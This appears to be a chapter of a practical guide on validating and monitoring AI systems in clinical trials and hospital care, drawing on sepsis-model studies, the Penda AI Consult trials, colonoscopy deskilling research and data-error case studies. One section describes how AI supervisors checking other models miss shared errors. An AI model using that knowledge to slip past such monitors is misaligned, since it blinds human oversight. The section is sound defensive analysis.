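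A hospital should test the software alone, its staff alone and the two together on the same cases before it adopts a review arrangement. If the two together make a larger number of serious errors than the software alone, the hospital should change the review or move the reviewers to work where they catch more errors than they introduce.

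## Validating the pipeline and monitoring it in use

Validation means showing, before anyone relies on a system, that it does its intended job well enough. The first part is finding the right answer for every test case, which a hospital needs in order to compare the software, the staff, and the two together. A good result applies only to the version, patients and equipment in the test, so somebody also has to monitor the system afterwards. The amount of validation and monitoring should depend on the risk. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting blamed needlessly heavy validation and long pilots on a failure to separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones.

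### Agreeing on the right answers

A reference standard is a set of answers that people accept as correct. To create one for the adverse-event entries in the invented trial, two clinicians could each read the test participants' notes and list the events, without seeing the language model's drafts or each other's lists. A third clinician would settle disagreements. If the first two clinicians started from the drafts, automation bias could lead them to leave the model's mistakes in place, and the model would look more accurate than it is.

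Human reviewers often disagree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, asked 108 physicians to grade the records of 5,666 visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The physicians did not know that some of Penda's clinicians were using an AI tool. Two physicians independently graded each of 1,387 visits. Although the physicians had training and an example of every grade, their agreement on whether a visit contained an error had a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

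A kappa of 0.25 is low. If two reviewers each find an error in 30% of visits, they would agree on 58% of visits by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 68.5%. Such disagreements partly cancel out when researchers compare thousands of visits, but one reviewer's opinion is a poor basis for judging a single output. A sponsor should measure how well its reviewers agree before it sets a target for the software, because it makes no sense to require a model to match one clinician 95% of the time if a second clinician would match her only 70% of the time.

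### Testing on local patients

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, was 0.63, where random guessing would get 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in getting antibiotics, so doctors learned little from the alerts that they did not already suspect.

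Epic has since replaced the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed coefficients, while version 2, released in November 2022, is trained on data from a hospital's own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

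Even the better model needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and another at 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed many more patients. The company's own figures cannot reliably replace a local test. Wong and colleagues' results broadly support the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for version 2, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally performed worse in outside tests than in the company's reports, and that results varied widely between hospitals.

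A good way to test a model locally is to run it silently, so that it calculates scores that staff do not see. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used data from a silent run of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, in three hospitals around Boston. The model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups, but not across age groups. At the same threshold, it caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It also raised false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the true detection rate in that group could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. Still, a hospital that looked only at the overall detection rate of 62% would not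 know that the model might miss most cases in young adults.

### How many alerts are true

A model can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition it looks for. Suppose 2% of patients have sepsis, and the software flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). Of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and 16 of these trigger an alert. Of the 980 without sepsis, 98 also trigger one, so only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are true.

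In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition, the share of alerts that are true is:

*p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

Changing one figure at a time shows which matters most:

| Change | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
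| 10% of patients have sepsis | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Real results are close to those in the example. In the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied, 14.5% of stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the figure ranged from 13% to 26%.

These percentages count each hospital stay once, but Epic's model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, it did for only 4% of the high scores, which means 24 false alarms for every true one. A hospital should ask a vendor whether its figure is per stay or hourly, because the hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences.

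Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, and they recommend muting, although it cannot make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues' results suggest that muting can do harm, because the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when they simulated an eight-hour mute, probably because an early false alarm blocked a later true one. A safer rule might allow another alert during the mute if the patient's score rises sharply, but a hospital should test this on its own past data first.

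Whether 14% is good enough depends on what staff do in response to the alert. If a nurse spends three minutes at the bedside after each alert, she finds one patient with sepsis for about every 21 minutes of work. That is an excellent use of her time if doctors had not already noticed the sepsis. If every alert led straight to antibiotics, about six patients would get them unnecessarily for each one who needed them.

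### Testing the whole chain

A pipeline can perform poorly overall even when each stage performs well. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline that uses language models to find published studies and combine their results. If each stage handles 95% of items correctly, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 60% of items (0.95¹⁰) pass through all ten stages without an error.

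Lin and Yeh point out that this substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors along the way. If a check after every stage caught 70% of them, each stage would leave errors in only 1.5% of items, and 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, of items would have no errors after ten stages. Many errors also do not spread. A pipeline that wrongly leaves out one study loses that study's data but does not necessarily misread the others. And some stages, such as a tested statistical program, should make almost no errors of this kind.

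The assumption that errors at different stages are independent is also doubtful. If the same illegible 5% of records caused errors at all ten stages, 95% of records would be processed correctly, but if each stage introduced errors into a different 5%, only 50% would be. The calculation therefore can't replace a test of the whole pipeline.

Some faults appear only when steps are combined. Suppose the patch records times in universal time and the endpoint program reads them as local time. Each passes its own tests, but together they assign some heartbeats to the wrong day. In *Understanding And Preserving Data Flow Integrity In AI-Assisted Clinical Trials*, Wydner, a consultant who used to work at the FDA, argues that sponsors should therefore look after the whole flow of information and not just the database. A sponsor that cannot reconstruct how its data changed along the way may, in Wydner's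 view, fail to prove adequate oversight, even if the original records survive.

The sponsor of the invented trial could test for such faults by sending 20 made-up participants through a separate copy of the pipeline. One might take the patch off for ten days. Another might have an irregular rhythm that continues past midnight on the night the clocks change, and a third might have notes that say "light-headed" but never "dizzy". The sponsor would know the correct endpoint and adverse-event entries for each participant. If a result is wrong, the sponsor can find the fault by checking the data after every step. Each program should also reject a file in the wrong format. Lin and Yeh's pipeline has written rules for the files passed between stages, but no software enforces those rules yet, and Lin and Yeh have not published any validation results.

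### Testing under real conditions and after updates

Some problems appear only in daily use. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the record while the clinician works and warns of possible mistakes. In early tests, acknowledging one warning could set off another check before the clinician had finished typing, causing a stream of pointless pop-ups. Penda's engineers fixed this before the launch. After the launch, staff who sat with clinicians at work found that responses were too slow, because many clinics were sending requests at once. The engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds. A validation test should therefore include a realistic number of users, and somebody should watch them work.

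A good validation result may not hold after an update. AI Consult lets Penda swap language models easily, but each swap creates a system that nobody has validated. Lin and Yeh warn that commercial providers withdraw old models, so a sponsor may have to switch in the middle of a trial. The sponsor should keep a fixed set of test cases and run the old and new versions on all of them.

The sponsor should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 entries right and the new one gets 960. The new version may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30 others. If those 30 include several deaths recorded as minor events, the sponsor should reject the update despite its higher score. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the sponsor should run each case through it several times. The sponsor should also withhold some test cases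 from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the system until it passes.

Changes outside the model also need testing. In the earlier example of the delayed alert, the update that caused the delay did not change the heart-rhythm software. After any update, the service provider should send a test alert all the way to a doctor's phone.

### Finding a faulty hospital or sensor

Once a trial is running, staff at one hospital cannot see whether its data look odd compared with data from the other hospitals. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Stansbury, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) notes that an investigator may not even have access to her participants' data from wearables or electronic questionnaires. Centralised monitoring brings these sources together and compares participants, hospitals and devices.

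Suppose participants in the invented trial spend an average of 8% of their time in atrial fibrillation, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between participants. The average for a hospital with 40 participants would then have a standard error of 10/√40, or about 1.6 points. A hospital averaging 3% would be about three standard errors below the rest. Chance would produce a gap this large at one or more of the ten hospitals in fewer than 2% of trials. The monitor should call the hospital but not assume a fault, since its patients may be healthier.

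A faulty batch of patches that the sponsor spread across all ten hospitals would hardly affect this comparison. To find it, monitors have to sort the same data by batch number. Sorting by software version or by the hour of upload can reveal other faults. Monitors can do all this without knowing who takes the drug. They should look at the spread of values as well as the average, because a sensor that reports exactly 4.0% every day is probably broken, even if its average looks normal.

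Statistical monitoring works better when combined with what people notice at the sites. Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*, describe a diabetes trial with 67 participants at 11 sites. Each month, a central team reviewed figures such as protocol deviations and late data entry, while the monitors who dealt with the sites scored them on 17 items, including the quality of source documents. The figures and scores together revealed one problem site, where monitors had been checking only part of the data. The team returned it to full checking, found the cause of a critical error and corrected it. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one site in a small trial and the company had chosen sites it already knew for reduced checking. But the method needed no special technology, so even a small sponsor can copy it.

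### Missing and late data

A patch that has stopped sending data raises no alerts, so on a list of alerts its wearer looks healthy. The monitoring system should therefore check for missing files. If 400 participants are wearing patches, 400 files should arrive each night, and the system should list any missing ones by hospital, patch batch and phone type. It should also count the empty entries in each field daily, which would reveal the loss of a field the next morning. In the Penda study, the field for the patient's main complaint was missing from the records after 9 April 2025, and the researchers had to leave later visits out of their analysis of history-taking.

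Missing data can also make a model look better than it is. Epic's version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who already had sepsis by then, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives an early alert for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. A hospital could raise that percentage without changing the model by getting blood results sooner.

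The longest delays matter more than the typical delay. If 95 of 100 alerts arrive within a minute and five take ten hours, the median delay is still under a minute. The service provider should report the longest delay and the number of alerts that missed the time limit.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in data, patients or practice after deployment that alters how well a system performs. A hospital can look for it in the system's inputs, outputs and accuracy.

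Inputs are the easiest part of the pipeline to monitor because nobody has to know the correct outputs. A common measure of change in inputs, the population stability index, divides a variable such as age into bands. For each band, it multiplies (new share − old share) by the natural logarithm of (new share / old share), and it adds up the results. If the shares haven't changed, the index is 0. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients were aged 34 to 69 during validation and 40% were older, and the shares are now reversed. The index is then 2 × 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.16.

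The index measures the size of a change but not its effect on patients. Among patients without sepsis in Tuttle and colleagues' data, the sepsis model raised false alarms for 9% of those aged 34 to 69 and 32% of those who were older. At these rates, the change in age would raise the overall false-alarm rate from about 18% to 23%, even though the software is the same. A change in wristband colour could also produce an index of 0.16 without affecting patients.

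The simplest way to monitor outputs is to track how often the software raises an alert. If it normally flags 10% of 500 patients a week, the number will fall between about 37 and 63 in 19 weeks out of 20 if the variation is due only to chance. A week with 80 alerts needs an explanation, which might be an outbreak of flu or a laboratory that has changed its units.

Only a comparison with correct answers can show whether accuracy has changed, and those answers usually come from people regularly checking a random sample of outputs. But the alerts can distort those answers. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can count as correct partly because of those orders. An alert can also count as false because it led to treatment that prevented sepsis. Wong and colleagues found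 that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely, but they say the problem has no standard solution. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Whether anyone acts on the alerts

An accurate alert helps only if somebody responds to it. Korom and colleagues' study of Penda measured that response. The tool, AI Consult, shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or leave it. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in 15 clinics and recorded nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen.

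Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check on some part of the visit was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so the tool made little difference. Penda then began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues coached others, managers explained the tool's strengths and limits, and clinicians saw how their own rates compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

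In this later period, physicians who graded the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, which could have been chance. The coaching probably helped, but Penda had also fixed the slow responses by then, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each change. OpenAI, which makes the language model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

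The share of visits left in red is a convenient but incomplete measure. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, the error rate was about the same in red and green visits. A clinician who knows her manager tracks the figure might also reword the record until the alert disappears.

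*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the same tool that measured patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit, although the tool may have a modest one.

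Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered the clinician's choice justified in 28%. A hospital that monitored only the quality of the advice would have seen no problem. Hospitals need to track the advice, clinicians' responses to it and, where possible, patients' outcomes.

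### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Another AI system can check every output when there are too many for people to read. The Duke experts suggest "supervisory" agents that assess the main model's outputs as it runs, watch for drift and alert a person when a result passes a preset threshold. In the invented trial, such an agent could compare all 20,000 drafted entries with the notes overnight and pass the doubtful ones to hospital staff. The experts also warn that these agents add complexity and new ways to fail, and that they need research of their own.

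The main limitation of using one model to supervise another is that both may miss the same errors, because they were trained on similar text or come from the same company. Suppose the drafting model makes 400 errors. The supervising model caught 90% of the errors planted in a test, so the sponsor expects 40 to remain. But half of the real errors involve phrases that both models misinterpret, and the supervising model catches only 10% of those. It therefore catches 20 of these 200 errors and 180 of the other 200, leaving 200 undetected. The test was misleading because a person had invented the errors. A better test would use errors that clinicians had found in the drafting model's own work.

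Asking the same model twice helps even less. Lin and Yeh's pipeline has one model screen each study twice, and they note that agreement between the two passes measures how stable the model's decisions are, not how good they are. The two passes would agree even if the model misread "light-headed" the same way both times.

Korom and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI supervisor is right. Physicians and two OpenAI models graded the visits, and the models' grades mostly showed larger benefits. Treatment errors, for example, fell by 13% in the physicians' grading and by 19% or 22% in the models'. The models' grades may have been biased towards records that another OpenAI model had helped to shape. But the models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with one another, and inconsistent human grading can make a real benefit look smaller.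 The study cannot show which explanation is right.

A sponsor can reduce the danger by choosing a supervisor from a different developer and, more importantly, by giving it different information. A fixed rule that compares the entries with hospital admission records will detect a missing hospital stay however the doctor described it. The supervisor should be able to send more entries for human review but not exempt any from existing human checks. Somebody also has to check the supervisor, for example by confirming each day that it flags a known error in a test file.

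### Deciding in advance when to stop

When a system starts to go wrong, everyone has a reason to wait for more data, because stopping is expensive and the next week may look better. It is therefore best to set limits beforehand. Some trials already use quality tolerance limits, which are thresholds that trigger an investigation when crossed. When Stansbury and colleagues surveyed research firms about 2020, only 11% of ongoing trials had these limits, as did 27% of trials that started that year. They suspect that sponsors avoid the limits because any breach must be disclosed in the trial's final report, which sponsors fear will endanger the drug's approval.

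These are example limits for the invented trial. The sponsor should base its own on the validation results.

| What to watch | Investigate | Stop and use the fallback | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test alert to each hospital | Arrives more than 10 minutes late | Has not arrived after 30 minutes | Service provider's duty manager |
| Patch files missing overnight | 5% of participants | 20% of participants | Sponsor's data manager |
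| Errors in a weekly sample of 100 drafted entries | 4 | 8, or any death recorded as a minor event | Sponsor's safety doctor |
| Average gap between the software's atrial fibrillation totals and cardiologists' readings | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points | Trial statistician |

Each job title in the last column needs a named person, as in the responsibility table. This person must be allowed to act without asking for permission, even if it delays the trial, and should not be someone whose bonus depends on finishing on time. The plan should state who may restart the system and what evidence they need. Otherwise, someone may switch it back on just because the queue is growing.

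### Working without the system

Stopping a system helps only if people can still do the work. If the patch software fails, doctors cannot read all the traces themselves, because at half an hour for each day of recording, 400 participants would need 200 hours of reading a day, or 25 people working full time. The fallback has to be smaller but still cover the urgent danger. For example, a simple rule on a separate server could flag very fast heart rates, and nurses could phone the participants at highest risk. Everyone else would get a message that nobody is currently monitoring their heart, with a reminder of which symptoms require an ambulance. The adverse-event entries are easier, because hospital staff can write the most serious ones by hand and leave the rest for a week.

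Staff may also have lost some of the skill the fallback requires. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

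The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the drop in detection rate. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is a more serious objection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas, the more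 dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same.

A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio, unadjusted for differences between patients, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss is still possible. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but it is adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the two studies measured slightly different things. Less experienced doctors did better while using AI but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. Three of these seven doctors performed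 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for this group is less certain.

Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but not an established effect. Replying to letters about their Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating. For a hospital planning a fallback, it matters little whether its doctors have lost a skill or merely got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, because either could lead them to miss more when the system fails.

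One of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), proposes that staff practise regularly with the AI off and that their performance be measured separately with and without it. This would let a hospital find out for itself whether its staff are losing skill, instead of waiting for larger studies. If the AI improves detection, though, patients who come on practice days get worse care, so the hospital should do as much practice as it can on recorded cases. It should also rehearse a complete shutdown at least once, when extra staff are on hand, and count how many patients the team can safely look after without the software.

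## Tracing errors, correcting them and settling liability

When a team stops a system because its results look wrong, the fallback protects patients for the time being. Somebody still has to find the fault, correct every result it affected and tell the people who relied on those results. If the fault harmed a patient, a court may have to decide who pays. All of this depends on records the team kept before it knew anything was wrong.

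### Working backwards from a wrong result

Suppose the invented trial's final results give one participant's time in atrial fibrillation as 5%, but a cardiologist who reads his traces gets 9%. The simplest way to find the fault is to work back from the reported figure one step at a time.

The statistician first reruns the stored program on the stored data. She gets 5% again, so nobody altered the figure afterwards. She then averages the participant's 90 daily totals by hand and also gets 5%, so the program averaged them correctly. The daily totals come from the patch software, and they drop from about 9% to 4.5% on the eleventh day, 3 March, when the software changed from version 2.0 to version 2.1. The manufacturer runs the original traces through version 2.0 and gets 9% throughout. Version 2.1 ignored episodes shorter than 60 seconds, although the protocol counts any episode of 30 seconds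 or more.

The sponsor can now list every file that version 2.1 processed and correct them all. If the files carried no version number, the statistician would know only that something had changed on 3 March.

| Step back | What to find out | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who decided, and which result they had in front of them | Signed minutes; the exact version of the report |
| Output | Whether a rerun gives the same figure | Stored output with its date, time and program |
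| Code and model | Which version ran, and with what settings | Programs, model versions, settings, test results |
| Transformed data | Where the value first goes wrong | The data before and after each transformation; counts of records sent and received |
| Source record | What the sensor or clinician originally recorded | The original file or note; the audit trail of later changes |

For trials of medicines, ICH makes the sponsor responsible for most of these records. Under section 3.16.2, the sponsor should ensure that data transformations and derivations are traceable. It should also keep the statistical programs used to produce the reported results, with evidence that they were checked, and protect dated outputs against changes. Any correction to the data should identify the person or computer system that made it and be supported by source records from around the time of the original entry.

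Rerunning works less well for a language model, because its answers vary and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that wrote the original entry. The sponsor therefore has to store the model's inputs and outputs. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a chain of records for AI agents that pass work to one another. The chain runs from the source data to the decision, the action and its effect, with one entry for each handoff. Without those entries, a sponsor might discover that an adverse event in the hospital note was missing from the database, but not which agent had dropped it.

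A single missing record can make an error impossible to correct. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange et al., 2025) describes a trial in which a staff member worked down the list of treatment assignments by hand, skipping some lines and using others for several participants. The database did not accept duplicate identity numbers, so the trial coordinator created new ones but kept no record linking them to the old ones. Nobody could later tell whether those participants had received the treatment the list assigned them.

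Correcting an error is also riskier once the trial is unblinded, because people can see which corrections would favour the drug. ICH allows changes to the data or the planned analysis at this stage only in exceptional circumstances, such as a discrepancy that makes the results unreliable. The sponsor must document and justify the change and describe it in the clinical trial report. The investigator must authorise any change to the data, and the audit trail must include it.

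In the example, each investigator would authorise new totals for her own participants. She can't check thousands of totals against the traces, so she should ask for the rule behind the changes. A sound rule would be to reprocess every file from version 2.1, in both treatment groups, and accept the new totals whether they rise or fall. She should refuse if the sponsor wants to reprocess only the files that look odd.

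### What an audit trail cannot show

An audit trail can prove that an investigator's account approved entry 4,112 at 16:42, but not that she read the entry or, if colleagues share passwords, that she was the person at the keyboard. How long the entry was open is only a rough guide to whether anyone read it. Measuring how well reviewers check entries requires a test with planted errors.

The audit trail also omits whatever happened outside the system, such as a nurse mentioning in the corridor that she doubted a sensor, or a manager telling reviewers to clear the queue by Friday. A required "reason for change" is of little use if everyone types "correction". It is better to ask for a full sentence only when somebody overrides a serious finding.

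Keeping records can change how people work. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems in fields such as commerce and finance. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the change positive. Some employees became more careful about documentation. But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

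The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they were reporting impressions, so the survey can't show how common such evasion is in hospitals. But hospital reviewers have the same incentive. Some will leave an entry open without reading it if the hospital rewards them for keeping each one open for two minutes, or make trivial changes if it counts how often they correct the software.

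ICH's rules offer some protection against the bulk changes, because a trial system should keep the original value and every later one. The audit trail would show both the alteration and its reversal, but somebody has to look for them. A sponsor could compare the number of changes in the week before an audit with the number in an ordinary week. It should also avoid using the same records to find faults in the system and to rank staff, since people who fear the ranking have a reason to tamper with them.

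### A trial with its groups reversed

In 2018 the medical journal *JAMA* published a trial of a programme for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that often puts patients in hospital. Researchers in Baltimore had randomly assigned 240 patients to usual care or to three months of help managing their illness at home. They reported that the programme significantly reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits for COPD.

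The original result was the wrong way round because a computer program that prepared the data had swapped the group labels when recoding them from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. In the corrected analysis, patients in the hospital programme averaged 1.4 admissions and emergency visits in six months, compared with 0.7 under usual care, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The corrected article, *Effect of a Hospital-Initiated Program* by Aboumatar, Naqibuddin and colleagues (2019), replaced the original in October 2019, about eleven months after the original was published.

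The programmer was in the best position to catch the error. A table of the old labels against the new ones takes a minute to make and would have revealed the reversal. A second statistician would have reached the same wrong answer if they had started from the prepared file, so an independent check has to start from the original list of treatment assignments.

The wider team could also have caught the error. Yelland and colleagues advise researchers to report, for each group, a measurement that the treatment is bound to change, such as blood iron in a trial of iron tablets. They note that this shows when the analysis has swapped the group labels. In the COPD trial, the number of contacts with the programme's staff might have worked, since a table showing that the usual-care patients had received all the support would have been hard to overlook. The journal's editors and reviewers had much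 less chance of noticing the error, because the result was plausible and was what many people hoped for.

The researchers took responsibility for the error by reporting it themselves. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* describes how *JAMA* retracted the original article and published a corrected version with an editors' note. NEJM Journal Watch also had to amend its summary, and a review article in December 2020 still cited the retracted version. A hospital that had adopted the programme because of the original article would also have needed to learn of the correction.

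Some errors are harder to undo than two reversed labels, which one line of code can correct. In 2024 *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a Chinese trial which found that e-cigarettes helped more smokers to quit than nicotine gum did, then retracted the article two months later. Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024) quotes a notice in which the researchers call their coding errors "difficult to rectify" and report discrepancies in their calculations.

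A paper can be retracted for an honest mistake. In June 2026, *PLOS One* withdrew a study of US hospital policy after its author reported a coding error, and published a corrected version with the opposite conclusion about cause and effect (*Retraction*, 2026). Errors can also arise before analysis. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* examined 884 retraction notices and found problems with generating or acquiring data in 42% and with preparing or analysing it in 28%. These figures cover only errors that somebody found and that were serious enough for a retraction.

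### The English breast-screening incident

England invites women for breast X-rays every three years. In May 2018 the Health Secretary told Parliament that a computer algorithm had failed. According to the National Audit Office (2019), he estimated that 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation since 2009. Postelnicu, in *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*, reports that the Health Secretary estimated this might have shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women. Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the software had broadly worked as its designers intended.

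Most screening units invite all the women in an area together, according to their year of birth. A woman first invited at 49 normally gets her seventh and last invitation at 67, while a woman first invited at 52 gets hers at 70. In November 2013 a new service specification, the document that sets out what screening units must deliver, required invitations every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". Under this wording, a woman who had her last invitation at 67 was due another. The review believes that whoever wrote the sentence misunderstood the existing practice and did not mean to change it. Nobody altered the software or told the units about a new policy.

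When officials later looked for women who had missed an invitation, they treated the 2013 sentence as the rule and applied it to women from 2009 onwards. About 196,000 women received a letter. The review's figures divide them as follows:

| Women who received a letter | Number | Had they missed an invitation? |
|---|---|---|
| On the list by mistake | 74,000 | No |
| Due for another invitation only under the 2013 rule, but before it existed | 55,000 | No, in the review's opinion |
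| Due for another invitation only under the 2013 rule, after it existed | 62,000 | Only if the sentence counted as policy |
| Missed through typing errors, delays and similar faults | 5,000 | Yes |

By this count, the programme wrongly told about 129,000 women, or 65%, that they might have missed a screening. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) still described a system failure that affected over 120,000 women, because the specification required those invitations. The estimate of lives shortened fell to between zero and 34, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018).

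Examining the software could not settle the disagreement, because the disagreement was about what the software was supposed to do. Officials could look up when a woman was last invited, but none of the three organisations in charge could explain who had approved the 2013 sentence. An internal review by the consultancy PwC found the same lack of an audit trail, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Report details failings behind UK breast screening debacle*. A hospital or sponsor should therefore keep the same history for its rules as for its data, including who changed each rule, when and why.

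Several people could have caught the problems earlier. The 5,000 women had mostly missed out because staff had to type the same details into two systems, units fell behind schedule, or nobody acted on reports of women who were overdue. Regular local audits should have found these cases. The algorithm, which ran a trial of screening at other ages, also had a small fault. It calculated a woman's age from a date that units entered in different ways, so it could exclude a woman of 69. The company that maintained the software queried this date in 2009, and the government's manager for the system told it to carry on. In March 2017, a screening unit noticed that the algorithm ignored the month of birth. The contractor replied, correctly, that it was working as specified.

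During the investigation, the trial's researchers told Public Health England that the algorithm matched how the programme had always run. One of its own quality leads explained that nobody had ever precisely defined the upper age limit. Officials gave this advice too little weight. Checking a random sample of 100 of the women's records against the invitation rules would have helped, since only about three in every 100 letters went to a woman who had clearly missed a screening.

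The review did not blame any one person. The Health Secretary was ultimately accountable to Parliament, but three organisations shared the work: the health department set policy, NHS England bought the service, and Public Health England wrote the specification and checked quality. The programme had no senior responsible owner, whose job would have been to coordinate this work. The review also found that NHS England had failed to hold screening units to contracts that included the 2013 wording.

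Women under 72 on the list automatically received a new appointment, and older women could ask for one. The UK government's *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2019) accepted all the recommendations. The upper age limit, which nobody remembered approving, became official when the government kept it at 70 years and 364 days for the time being, according to its *Independent Breast Screening Review report government response* (2019).

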